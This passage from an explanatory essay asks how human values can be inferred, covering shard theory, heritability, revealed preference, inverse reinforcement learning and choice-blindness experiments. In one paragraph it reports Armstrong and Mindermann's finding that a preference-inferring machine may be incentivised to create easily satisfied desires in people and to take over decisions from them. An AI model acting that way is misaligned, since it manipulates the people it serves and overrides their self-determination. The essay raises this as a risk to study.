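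Shards form around what the baby was thinking about when the reward came, in this case the juice, so she comes to want juice and not the reward signal itself. Pope and Turner think this is why most people wouldn't want an electrode that stimulated their reward circuits directly. An adult who likes juice can foresee that she would drink less of it if she had the electrode.

In this theory, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, usually ones like those in which it formed. People who would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them seldom donate the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Pope and Turner suggest that this is because people mostly learned to care for children face to face. Mara's concern for her family might similarly be stronger at breakfast than when her manager asks for volunteers. This resembles John Zaller's idea that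 survey answers depend on which stored considerations come to mind, but the theory also proposes how those considerations formed.

The theory is hard to test because someone can invent a suitable history for almost any behaviour. Pope and Turner replied that it does rule some behaviours out. For instance, it gives no reason why people would become timid among tall sunflowers, and they don't. But one reader soon suggested that people could have learned to be timid in nature, and that sunflowers might stand for nature. Pope and Turner also mention a pigeon experiment whose results seem to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon a project one has already invested in. They present the juice story as speculation.

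### Can genes produce a fear of death?

Turner supports the theory by arguing that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, or build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about family or about cheating on a partner. Genes can connect nerves from the tongue to a reward circuit because those nerves develop in predictable places. But people have to learn what death is, and the idea probably ends up in different brain cells in each person, so genes can't specify in advance where to connect to it.

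An inborn circuit could find the idea of a person if that idea always formed in roughly the same place in the brain. Turner argues that such a circuit would miss its target in people blind from birth, whose brains are organised very differently, yet they care about others too. In 2024, Turner raised the probability that genes do reach several such thoughts from 3% to 30%, after researchers found a way to direct what an artificial network learns into a chosen part of it.

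Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied in 2022 that shard theory makes the newborn mind too much of a blank slate. He cited evidence that political, moral and religious values are moderately heritable, and that growing up in the same family has surprisingly little effect on them. He also thought Turner's argument proved too much, because genes build eyes and hearts without access to a finished one, and he saw no reason they couldn't build values the same way.

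The charge surprised Pope, who had assumed that genes explain about half of the variation in most traits, including values. Shard theory is about how genes have their effect, and twin studies don't settle that. People who differ genetically in how rewarding they find a smile could come to value friendship differently without having any gene for friendship. Turner made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though probably no one is born with a circuit for mathematics. The comparison with eyes is also weaker than it looks, because eyes develop in much the same way in everyone, while people's ideas of death depend on what they have learned.

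Miller's argument about age is harder to answer. He reasoned that if genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and the rest comes from experience, heritability should fall as people grow up. For many traits it rises instead, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with AI in mind, replied that people need time to find ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. For example, a sheltered child can't adopt authoritarian views until she comes across them, even if they would suit her well.

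*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025) tested something close to Byrnes's example. Adult twins did differ more in authoritarianism than adolescent twins, but this was because the surroundings they shared had become more important, not because genetic differences mattered more. The study also found that parents pass on authoritarianism through upbringing as well as genes, but that upbringing has almost no such effect on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. So the German study's finding of almost no parental influence on basic values does not hold for every attitude.

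### Innate drives and learned desires

Much of the dispute comes from using "values" to mean both innate drives and learned desires, which Byrnes separates. A person might like a particular brand of chocolate, river, neighbour and thousands of other things, and nobody supposes that each has its own gene. Genes might still affect how sweet things taste to her or how much she enjoys company. Byrnes guesses that it would take thousands of lines of computer code to describe the inborn reward system, and millions or billions to describe everything one adult wants.

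In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns over a lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Some of these drives are social, and Byrnes thinks compassion, spite and the sense of justice develop from them.

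Byrnes therefore has to solve Turner's problem of how a learned idea, such as that of being insulted, can set off an inborn reaction. Byrnes suggests that the brain can learn the connection. An inborn detector responds to something simple, such as the rough appearance of a face, and directs attention to it. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, then learns which patterns in the cortex tend to go with that response. After enough practice, the thought alone produces the reaction. Genes don't need to specify where in the cortex the thought will be, because evolution can rely on nearly every baby seeing faces, much as Miller would expect. This is only a sketch, but it shows that Turner could be right about direct wiring even if quite specific social feelings have an inborn basis.

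Innate drives don't match everyday ideas neatly, so in *Social drives 1* Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward" as labels for loose clusters of situations that trigger them. A drive's effects also depend on whom a person regards as a friend. *Social drives 2* gives the hypothetical example of two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents must choose one dinner for everyone. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. Because Beth is making her evening worse, Alice begins to feel towards her as she would towards an enemy, and if this went far enough she would enjoy Beth's disappointment. The same innate drives can therefore produce kindness or spite, depending on what has happened between two people.

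Researchers still disagree about whether sociability is innate. Some have treated it as an acquired drive, and *The case for a primary social drive* (Christoffersen, 2025) traces the history of that view. If babies come to like company only because it brings food and comfort, someone raised very differently might never come to like it. *Reward Learning in a Social World* (2025) treats the need to belong as fundamental and describes the brain's reward circuits as co-opted to value contact with others. An observer who accepts this could assume that Mara wants some company before knowing anything about her, but would still have to find out whose company she wants.

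### How children's values form

According to *Value incoherence precedes value change*, studies of groups of children aged five to seven find much the same pattern of compatible and conflicting values as in adults, and the pattern becomes clearer as children grow. Children also begin to describe values in terms of thoughts, wishes and feelings. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed children from an average age of about seven and a quarter to nearly eight. At the later age, they used these terms more for values they thought unimportant than for important ones, perhaps because they connect the important ones with things they do every day. An observer may therefore learn as much from what a seven-year-old does with her friends as from her explanation of why friends matter.

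It is hard to show that parents shape these values. One study of parents and sons found an average correlation of 0.44 across the ten values and attributed it to parental influence, but Schermer and colleagues point out that genes could also produce it. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* (2026) summarises an East German study of 98 sets of parents and students, in which concern for others passed between the generations more reliably than self-interested values did. That study had no twins or adopted children, so it can't separate the effects of genes from those of parental influence either.

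The 1% that Kandler and colleagues attribute to parents probably understates parents' influence. A mother's talk about ambition might inspire one twin and put the other off, and the method would count both effects as individual experience. The figure also leaves out the effect of anything that almost all parents teach. Kandler and colleagues also cite research in which children's own values affected the values their parents tried to teach them.

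Kandler and colleagues suggest that friends the twins have in common may explain the 7% from other shared surroundings, and that separate friends may explain part of the much larger individual share. They didn't measure friendships, so this is a guess. Teachers and classmates probably matter as well. *Research on value development in the school context* (2025) also includes a parent's workplace among the influences on a child, though the child may never go there. If Mara's mother often missed dinner because she was kept late at the office, Mara may have learned something about work from that.

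The balance between genes and surroundings may also differ from value to value at this age. *Values in Middle Childhood* found no detectable genetic effect on how much seven-year-old twins valued openness to change. Surroundings the twins shared explained 19% of the differences, and surroundings they didn't share explained 81%. The German study, whose twins were mostly older, estimated the heritability of a similar measure at 41%. Both samples are small for this kind of estimate, so the difference may not reflect a real change with age.

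### What a complete learning history would leave out

An observer with a film of everything that ever happened to Mara could see that she first heard "family comes first" from her grandmother, that adults smiled whenever she repeated it, and that she was happiest on Sundays when everyone was home. The observer could also see that teachers and managers praised her for finishing what others had left undone. From this, the observer might predict which situations bring out her concern for her family and which make her stay at work. The film would help the observer choose among the four readings of her weekends, because a phrase she learned to please adults would have a different history from an attachment that grew out of time with her family.

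The film would not show how rewarding each event was. Two girls could get the same praise for a school prize, and one might enjoy it while the other felt embarrassed by the attention. Part of that difference may be inborn, so the observer would need to know something about Mara's drives as well as her past. The film would also miss what she was thinking when the reward came, which in shard theory affects what she learns. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that people can get a reward just by thinking. Mara might strengthen her attachment to her daughter by picturing her while working on a spreadsheet, and the film would not record that thought.

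Even with those facts, the observer would need to know how the brain turns experience into lasting tendencies. Pope and Turner take no position on the exact form of reinforcement learning the brain uses. They also leave imitation and moral reasoning for later work, although a person can revise her principles after an argument without anyone rewarding her for it. Small errors could matter a great deal. Identical twins who grow up together have the same genes and very similar experiences, yet their scores on a single value correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47 in the German study. Measurement error explains some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, but the rest suggests that an observer with an approximate history could infer a person's values only approximately.

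Even a perfect prediction of Mara's tendencies would not identify her considered values. Pope and Turner count a craving for doughnuts as a value, and say that someone can have it and want to be rid of it. Their theory would also count the aversion to divorce that Watson's man learned as a child, though he sees no reason for it. Miller raises a harder case, in which a person's values differ from those that her genes and family would predict. She may have rejected what she inherited after thinking about it, or years of propaganda may have turned her against it. A full history could show which books she read, who gave them to her and what they left out. But whether to call the result education or manipulation would depend on a normative assumption about which kinds of influence can properly shape a person's values.

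## What can be inferred from a person's choices?

Mara's calendar and bank statements record thousands of her choices. Economists have inferred preferences from such records since the 1930s, and computer scientists now do it with learning algorithms. Both groups can often predict what a person will do next. To infer her values, they must also assume something about how well her choices serve those values.

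### When choices reveal a ranking

A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone based on what they chose. Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices because he wanted to rid economics of utility, which earlier economists had understood as an amount of pleasure that nobody could measure. On his approach, if Mara buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same money or less, she reveals a preference for the one she bought.

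An observer can combine many revealed preferences into one ranking only if those preferences don't contradict each other. Economists call the basic condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that someone who chooses X when Y is available never later chooses Y over X when both are available.

Suppose Mara spends her spare money on meals out with her family and evening classes for her career. Basket A is two meals and four classes, and basket B is six meals and one class. She buys A in January and B in February, when prices might have changed in either of two ways:

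| | Price of a meal | Price of a class | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $20 | $40 | $200 | $160 | A |
| February, if classes cost more | $20 | $60 | $280 | $180 | B |
| February, if meals cost more and classes less | $40 | $20 | $160 | $260 | B |

In January Mara bought A when she could have bought B and kept $40, so she revealed a preference for A. If classes then become more expensive and she buys B, the observer can still rank A above B, because A would have cost $100 more than she spent. But if classes become cheaper and she buys B for $260 when she could have had A for $160, she also reveals a preference for B over A, and no ranking fits both months.

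A contradiction can also involve several baskets, as when someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain a theorem about such loops that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. In this theorem, a utility function gives each basket a score, with higher scores for baskets the person prefers. Some utility function explains a whole record of purchases if and only if the record contains no loop. A computer can check a record for loops fairly easily.

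The theorem assumes that people want more of the goods they buy. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without an assumption like this, every record of purchases would pass, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could have bought any of them. So economists who look only at purchases still start with an assumption about what shoppers want.

### Manners, duty and belief

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people's choices express more than their tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who would like an apple but declines it because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices violate the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, but they make sense if she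 wants both to have an apple and to be polite.

Sen also argued that people act on their commitments to moral ideas, conventions and other people, sometimes making themselves worse off. Mara might work one Saturday because she promised a colleague she would, and regret it.

Choices also depend on beliefs. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea, but on his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine and he hurries home. He likes tea as much as before, but the offer has presumably changed his opinion of his friend. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that most important choices depend on beliefs in this way. A student chooses a degree based on what she expects it to lead to, so an observer who doesn't know her expectations can't tell what she wants from it.

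Some preferences never show up in choices. People prefer winning a lottery to losing it, but they can't choose to win. Mara's strongest preference may be that her daughter stays healthy, but her bank statements would show little sign of it.

An economist could treat Erna's choices as consistent by counting "the last apple" and "an apple" as different goods. But if the economist distinguished options by every detail of the situation, each option would occur only once, and one choice would provide no evidence about the next.

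### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way for economists to respect people's choices even when some of those choices conflict. They rank option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the person's choices between A and B conflict, they leave the two unranked.

The imaginary student from earlier would pay between $5 and $30 for a bottle of wine, depending on the number she had just seen. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she prefers the wine to any sum below $5 and prefers any sum above $30 to the wine. The rule doesn't rank the wine against sums between those figures. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings never form loops, and that no other rule ranks more pairs of options without overruling somebody's choice.

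However, this approach leaves many comparisons unsettled. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if they counted every conceivable situation, conflicts might be so common that choices would be nearly useless as a guide. An analyst may then have to exclude some choices, such as those people make when someone has confused or manipulated them, and would have to justify excluding them.

Analysts must also decide which details belong to an option and which belong only to the act of choosing. One test the economists Bernheim and Rangel suggest is whether a detail stays the same when someone else makes the decision. A car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which Mara decides about her weekend belongs to the act of choosing. If she prefers home when asked on Monday and work when asked on Friday, her choices conflict. Some people would discount Friday's choice as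 a lapse of self-control. Others would discount Monday's because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices can't show which view is right.

Their rule also can't detect a mistake that someone always makes. If fear of her manager kept Mara at work every weekend, the rule would rank work above home. This follows from their aim, which is to treat choices themselves as a guide to welfare without asking what caused them. An observer who wants to know what Mara would stand by on reflection has to ask what caused her choices.

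### A formula for noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a formal stand-in for values that gives a number to each action in each situation. Early versions, from around 2000, searched for the reward function under which the observed behaviour did best compared with the alternatives. Most later versions allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

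The usual model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its value). For a choice between two options, this simplifies to

P(home) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more Mara values a weekend at home than one at work, and β is how reliably she acts on that difference. If β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either. When β is large, she almost always chooses the one she values more.

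Mara spent 10 of 50 weekends at home, so P(home) is 0.2. That makes exp(−βΔ) equal to 4, and βΔ equal to −1.39. Her calendar fixes only this product, and several readings give the same one:

| β | Δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.39 | She values work more and tends to act on it |
| +0.1 | −13.9 | She values work far more but chooses erratically |
| −1 | +1.39 | She values home more and tends to do the opposite |

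All three predict 10 weekends at home, and recording a thousand weekends would only make the estimate of the product more precise. Researchers normally assume that β is positive, which is sensible for most choices, since few people regularly order the meal they like least. But a frightened or weak-willed person may, in one part of her life, keep choosing what she values less, and Mara could be doing this with her weekends.

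Watching Mara in different circumstances helps if the observer also makes a suitable assumption. Suppose her overtime pay falls from $200 a weekend to $100, and she then spends half her weekends at home. At $100, βΔ is zero, so she values the two options equally. If the observer assumes that she would rather have more money than less, β must be positive, and leaving pay aside, a weekend at home is worth about $100 more to her than one at work. Without that assumption, her choices would fit equally well with her disliking money, preferring the office to home, and tending to choose whatever she likes less.

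### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is completely general. They model a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The number β is a very simple planner. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would answer any question, so further observation or questioning can't help.

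Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Suppose Mara works every weekend unless a child is ill or has a birthday, and someone claims that all she values is growing tomatoes. A planner that produces this pattern whatever a person values will produce it in a tomato lover too. Combined with that planner, the claim fits everything Mara does, and no other behaviour would refute it either, since a similar planner exists for any behaviour.

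Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They define regret as how far a course of action falls short of the best one under a given reward function. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. A helper that assumes nothing about Mara's planner can't rule that reward function out, so choosing a cautious compromise won't make it safe.

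### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The tomato story is absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work here. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out, and found three explanations that are very simple and also wrong:

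| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Always produces her actual behaviour | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
| 1 for whatever she would actually do, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | She wants everything she does and never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever she would actually do, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | She does the worst thing she can at every moment |

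These explanations are short because each consists of a program for Mara's behaviour plus a few extra lines. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function must produce her behaviour. A realistic account of Mara, in which she loves her family but fears her manager, must also specify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes.

Every explanation also has an opposite of about the same length. Suppose Mara values home but usually fails to act on it. We can reverse the sign of every reward and change the planner so that it reverses them back before using them. Her behaviour stays the same, just as βΔ does when β and Δ both change sign, but in the reversed account she values work.

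The theorem that any reward function can fit any behaviour holds without further conditions, but the results about length hold only for programming languages that can express the necessary steps briefly. Ordinary languages can, but someone could invent one in which the correct account of Mara had the shortest possible description, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule this out.

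Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer than the three absurd ones. They argue that a realistic account would have to give the exact size of every bias, such as how much a random number changes the price a person will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and a person can change her mind about it after hearing an argument. Thinkers have looked for a simple recipe for centuries without agreeing on one.

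A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) objected in a review published with the paper that an earlier draft relied on a strong assumption about this complexity without justifying it. The referee found the explanation convincing after reading a reply, and regarded the failure of simplicity as the paper's main new contribution. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not be enough, because a realistic account as short as the absurd ones would still be no simpler than its opposite. A helper would then not know whether Mara should go home or to the office.

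In physics, it is harmless for two theories to make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, and engineers could use either. But two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and still lead a machine to treat her very differently. One reader of the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. She might want it, or she might wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. One could similarly argue that everyone wants heroin and avoids it by mistake, since people who try it often behave as if they want more.

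People infer each other's wants every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. Their result still allows values to be inferred from choices if the observer adds something that the choices don't contain. Whether the inside of a brain could provide it is a separate question. Another of the NeurIPS referees objected that existing methods may not recover the true reward function but still perform well enough in practice. This is fair for a task like driving, where nearly everyone agrees on what good performance is. Mara's weekends are a harder case because people would disagree about what she ought to do.

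### Modelling known biases

One reply is to build people's known biases into the planner. In 2015 work that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman estimated people's preferences together with specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to whatever comes soonest). They showed that models which allow only for random mistakes can badly misjudge the preferences of people who repeatedly make the same mistake. If Mara gives in to her manager forty times, such a model treats each occasion as more evidence that she wanted to work.

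In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, people divide the value of something by one plus the number of days until it happens. Suppose that saying yes to her manager on Friday gives Mara 6 units of relief but loses her 10 units of enjoyment on Saturday. On Friday she compares 6 with 10/2 = 5, and says yes. On the Monday before, she compared 6/5 = 1.2 with 10/6 = 1.7, and planned to stay at home. An observer who knew both her plans and what she did could estimate the bias, because random errors would make her abandon plans to work as well as plans to stay at home. The observer would then conclude that she values Saturday at home more than the relief, although she nearly always works.

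This method improves on treating every choice as a sign of what she wants. But the observer has assumed that Friday's choice is the mistake, taking one side of a disagreement that Bernheim and Rangel could not settle by looking at choices. The method also corrects only for biases that somebody has thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible approach, in which a program starts with a planner that makes only random errors and then adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. They call this a promising first try, but it still needs a starting point close to rationality, which is also a normative assumption.

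### Stating the assumptions openly

If observers can't avoid normative assumptions, they can make few of them and say what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. The earlier assumption that Mara likes money fixed the sign of β and allowed the observer to put a price on her weekends. Most people would accept that assumption, but they would be less willing to accept that her choices on Fridays are mistakes. An observer who relies on a disputed assumption like that should expect others to reach different conclusions from the same calendar.

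A machine that acts on mistaken assumptions may do harm while being very confident that it is helping. The danger is greater if the machine can also change what people do. Suppose an advertising system gets Mara to buy something she would never have considered. Her behaviour fits at least two accounts. In the first, she is rational and now values the product. In the second, her values are unchanged and the system has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine gives even a small probability to the first account, its calculations may favour creating desires that are easy to satisfy. The machine also has an incentive to take over from a person who acts irrationally, since it could pursue her goals more efficiently than she does. They note that their model has no notion of self-determination. The machine would therefore need an assumption about which decisions Mara should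 make for herself, as well as one about what she values.

### Inferring values from other values

Even if an observer interpreted all of a person's choices correctly, those choices alone wouldn't show what the person prefers among the many options they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. Anyone can be confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, without having seen the cousin do anything about scorpions, because they can infer it from the cousin's probable concern for health and safety. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should likewise infer some of a person's values from that person's other values.

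The proposal relies on people valuing many things as a means to something else. In the paper's main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. The vaccination's value to her is any value it has in itself, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose that she rates having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and expects a 20% chance of flu without the vaccination and a 5% chance with it. If she doesn't value the injection for its own sake, its value to her is 100 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 15. If she thought she was immune, the vaccination's value to her would be 0. A standard utility function would record only that she values both the vaccination and staying well, not that she values the vaccination because it helps her stay well.

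This could help to distinguish the possible reasons Mara works weekends. If she works to pay for her child's treatment, she values overtime because she believes the treatment needs the money. An observer who knew this could predict that she would stay at home if an insurer agreed to pay, whereas someone who put work first would keep working. The same structure would let a machine predict her attitude to a kind of disaster that nobody has experienced, because she could see how it would threaten things she already cares about.

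De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research suggesting that brains calculate expected value in roughly this way, but has not tested the method, only argued for it. The method needs a few correctly identified values to start from, so it can add to what an observer already knows, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. It also assumes that people's values fit together rationally, which may not be true of general principles they have never reconciled with particular cases. False beliefs are another difficulty. If someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, a machine could serve his current desire to smoke or the desire he would have if he knew the risks. The paper leaves that choice open, but considered values require good information, so they would favour the second.

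### Training people to fit the model

The replies so far are attempts to make the model resemble people more closely. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead encouraged people to express their preferences the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring, they knew the reward function the algorithm was meant to recover.

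Most such algorithms use the noisy-choice formula, with Δ as the difference in points collected along the two routes. But people may judge a route by how good its decisions were. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination can collect more points in a short clip than one driving straight towards it, although the second is making better decisions. The researchers tried to move people towards each of these standards in turn:

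| Method | People in each group | Moved towards points collected? | Moved towards quality of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the standard in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game and test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

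For the last method, some participants were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", others were asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the control group was asked which path they preferred. In a version of the game with random events, neither of two reworded questions clearly moved people in the intended direction, and one moved them towards a standard it was not meant to promote.

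In most of the tests, the algorithm then recovered reward functions that led to better play. In the game with random events, though, the question about decision-making helped only when the algorithm had many answers to learn from. In the same game, people trained to judge by points collected followed that standard more closely than untrained people did, but the algorithm learned less well from the trained people's answers. In the test that used a second game, untrained people fitted the decision-quality standard better than trained people fitted the points standard, so the usual assumption in these algorithms may not describe well how people naturally compare routes.

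The groups were mostly small, and the experiments didn't involve participants' own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their methods as changing how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. They could keep it fixed because they had taught it to the participants. Nobody can hold what Mara values about her weekends fixed in this way. If someone trained her to judge each weekend by whether it reflected good decisions, and she began to say that she should be at home, the training might have helped her express a value she already held or given her a new one.

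## How well do people know and report their own values?

An observer who can't tell from Mara's calendar which of her weekends were mistakes could ask her. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, her reply is one more piece of behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption before treating it as evidence of her values. The natural assumption is that Mara knows what she values and reports it honestly. An anonymous questionnaire removes most of her reasons to lie, but she may still not know what she values. Psychologists have tested self-knowledge mainly by asking people to explain something they have just done, when the experimenter already knows part of the explanation.

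### Mistaken reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because they waited to see every pair before deciding. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

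In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the related answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Once they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. A psychology professor credited a vision of monkeys swinging from trees, and fewer than a third of the participants credited Maier's hint.

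People also report influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib did not change how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions as an outsider would, by applying general theories about what affects people, and that their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right.

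We can't infer from these experiments how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Comparing groups also doesn't show which people were influenced. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after memorising the words would have said it without them, and for those students "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation. People can also be wrong about what caused a choice without being wrong about their values. For example, a shopper can be wrong about why she picked the right-hand pair of stockings and still be right that she wants stockings that last.

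### Defending an answer you never gave

Choice blindness, which Nick Chater cites as evidence that the mind improvises its motives, bears more directly on values. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), participants pointed out only 13% of the switches. In most other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made.

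Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, which people tend to care about more than which of two strangers is better looking. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a clipboard. When participants folded back the first page, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should.

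Each participant discussed three answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the question, but 69% left at least one uncorrected. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the discussions. Counting only unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to correct answers that they had rated strongly, but they missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an endpoint of the scale.

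*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment before Sweden's 2010 election in which researchers altered voters' answers to a survey on 12 issues that divided the two main coalitions. Voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a group with unaltered answers. About 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. The paper also reports that 48% were open to changing sides, but this overstates how many changed their minds because it includes people who were undecided from the start.

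Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) did not find the effect on voting intentions in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

### A week later

These studies mostly measured opinions within minutes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling participants about the trick. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University rated policy proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted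 answers were on the opposite side from the original, and a week later 41% still were. About 12% of the unaltered answers had changed sides by then.

However, people accepted alterations mostly when they had been less sure of their answers, and some of those answers might have drifted anyway. Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones is fairer because the researchers assigned the alterations at random. In that comparison, an alteration moved answers about 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and about 5 points after a week. The lasting effect was modest, but the researchers produced it without giving people any arguments.

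Among those who accepted an alteration, people who had to give reasons for it moved about 10 points further in the short term than people who only had to confirm it. A second experiment with 232 participants showed the same pattern. An interviewer who asks Mara to justify an answer may therefore strengthen it, whether or not it was originally hers. The change seems to fade sooner with faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that the preference shift Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* was gone within a week.

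### Noticing and saying nothing

Critics suspect that many participants notice the switch and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56% of these switches as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the switches they hadn't reported. Hindsight may have helped, but before the explanation, 30 of the 41 had mentioned the wrong pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Of the ten people who had reported nothing during the task, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made.

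The result was less clear with faces. The 23 participants in that experiment later identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't reported. But they also failed to identify about half of those they had pointed out aloud, so forgetting could explain much of the low rate. In both experiments, people's pupils widened when a wrong picture appeared, even if they said nothing. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered political answers they hadn't challenged. Neither result proves that people knew about the switch, since a person can be surprised without working out why.

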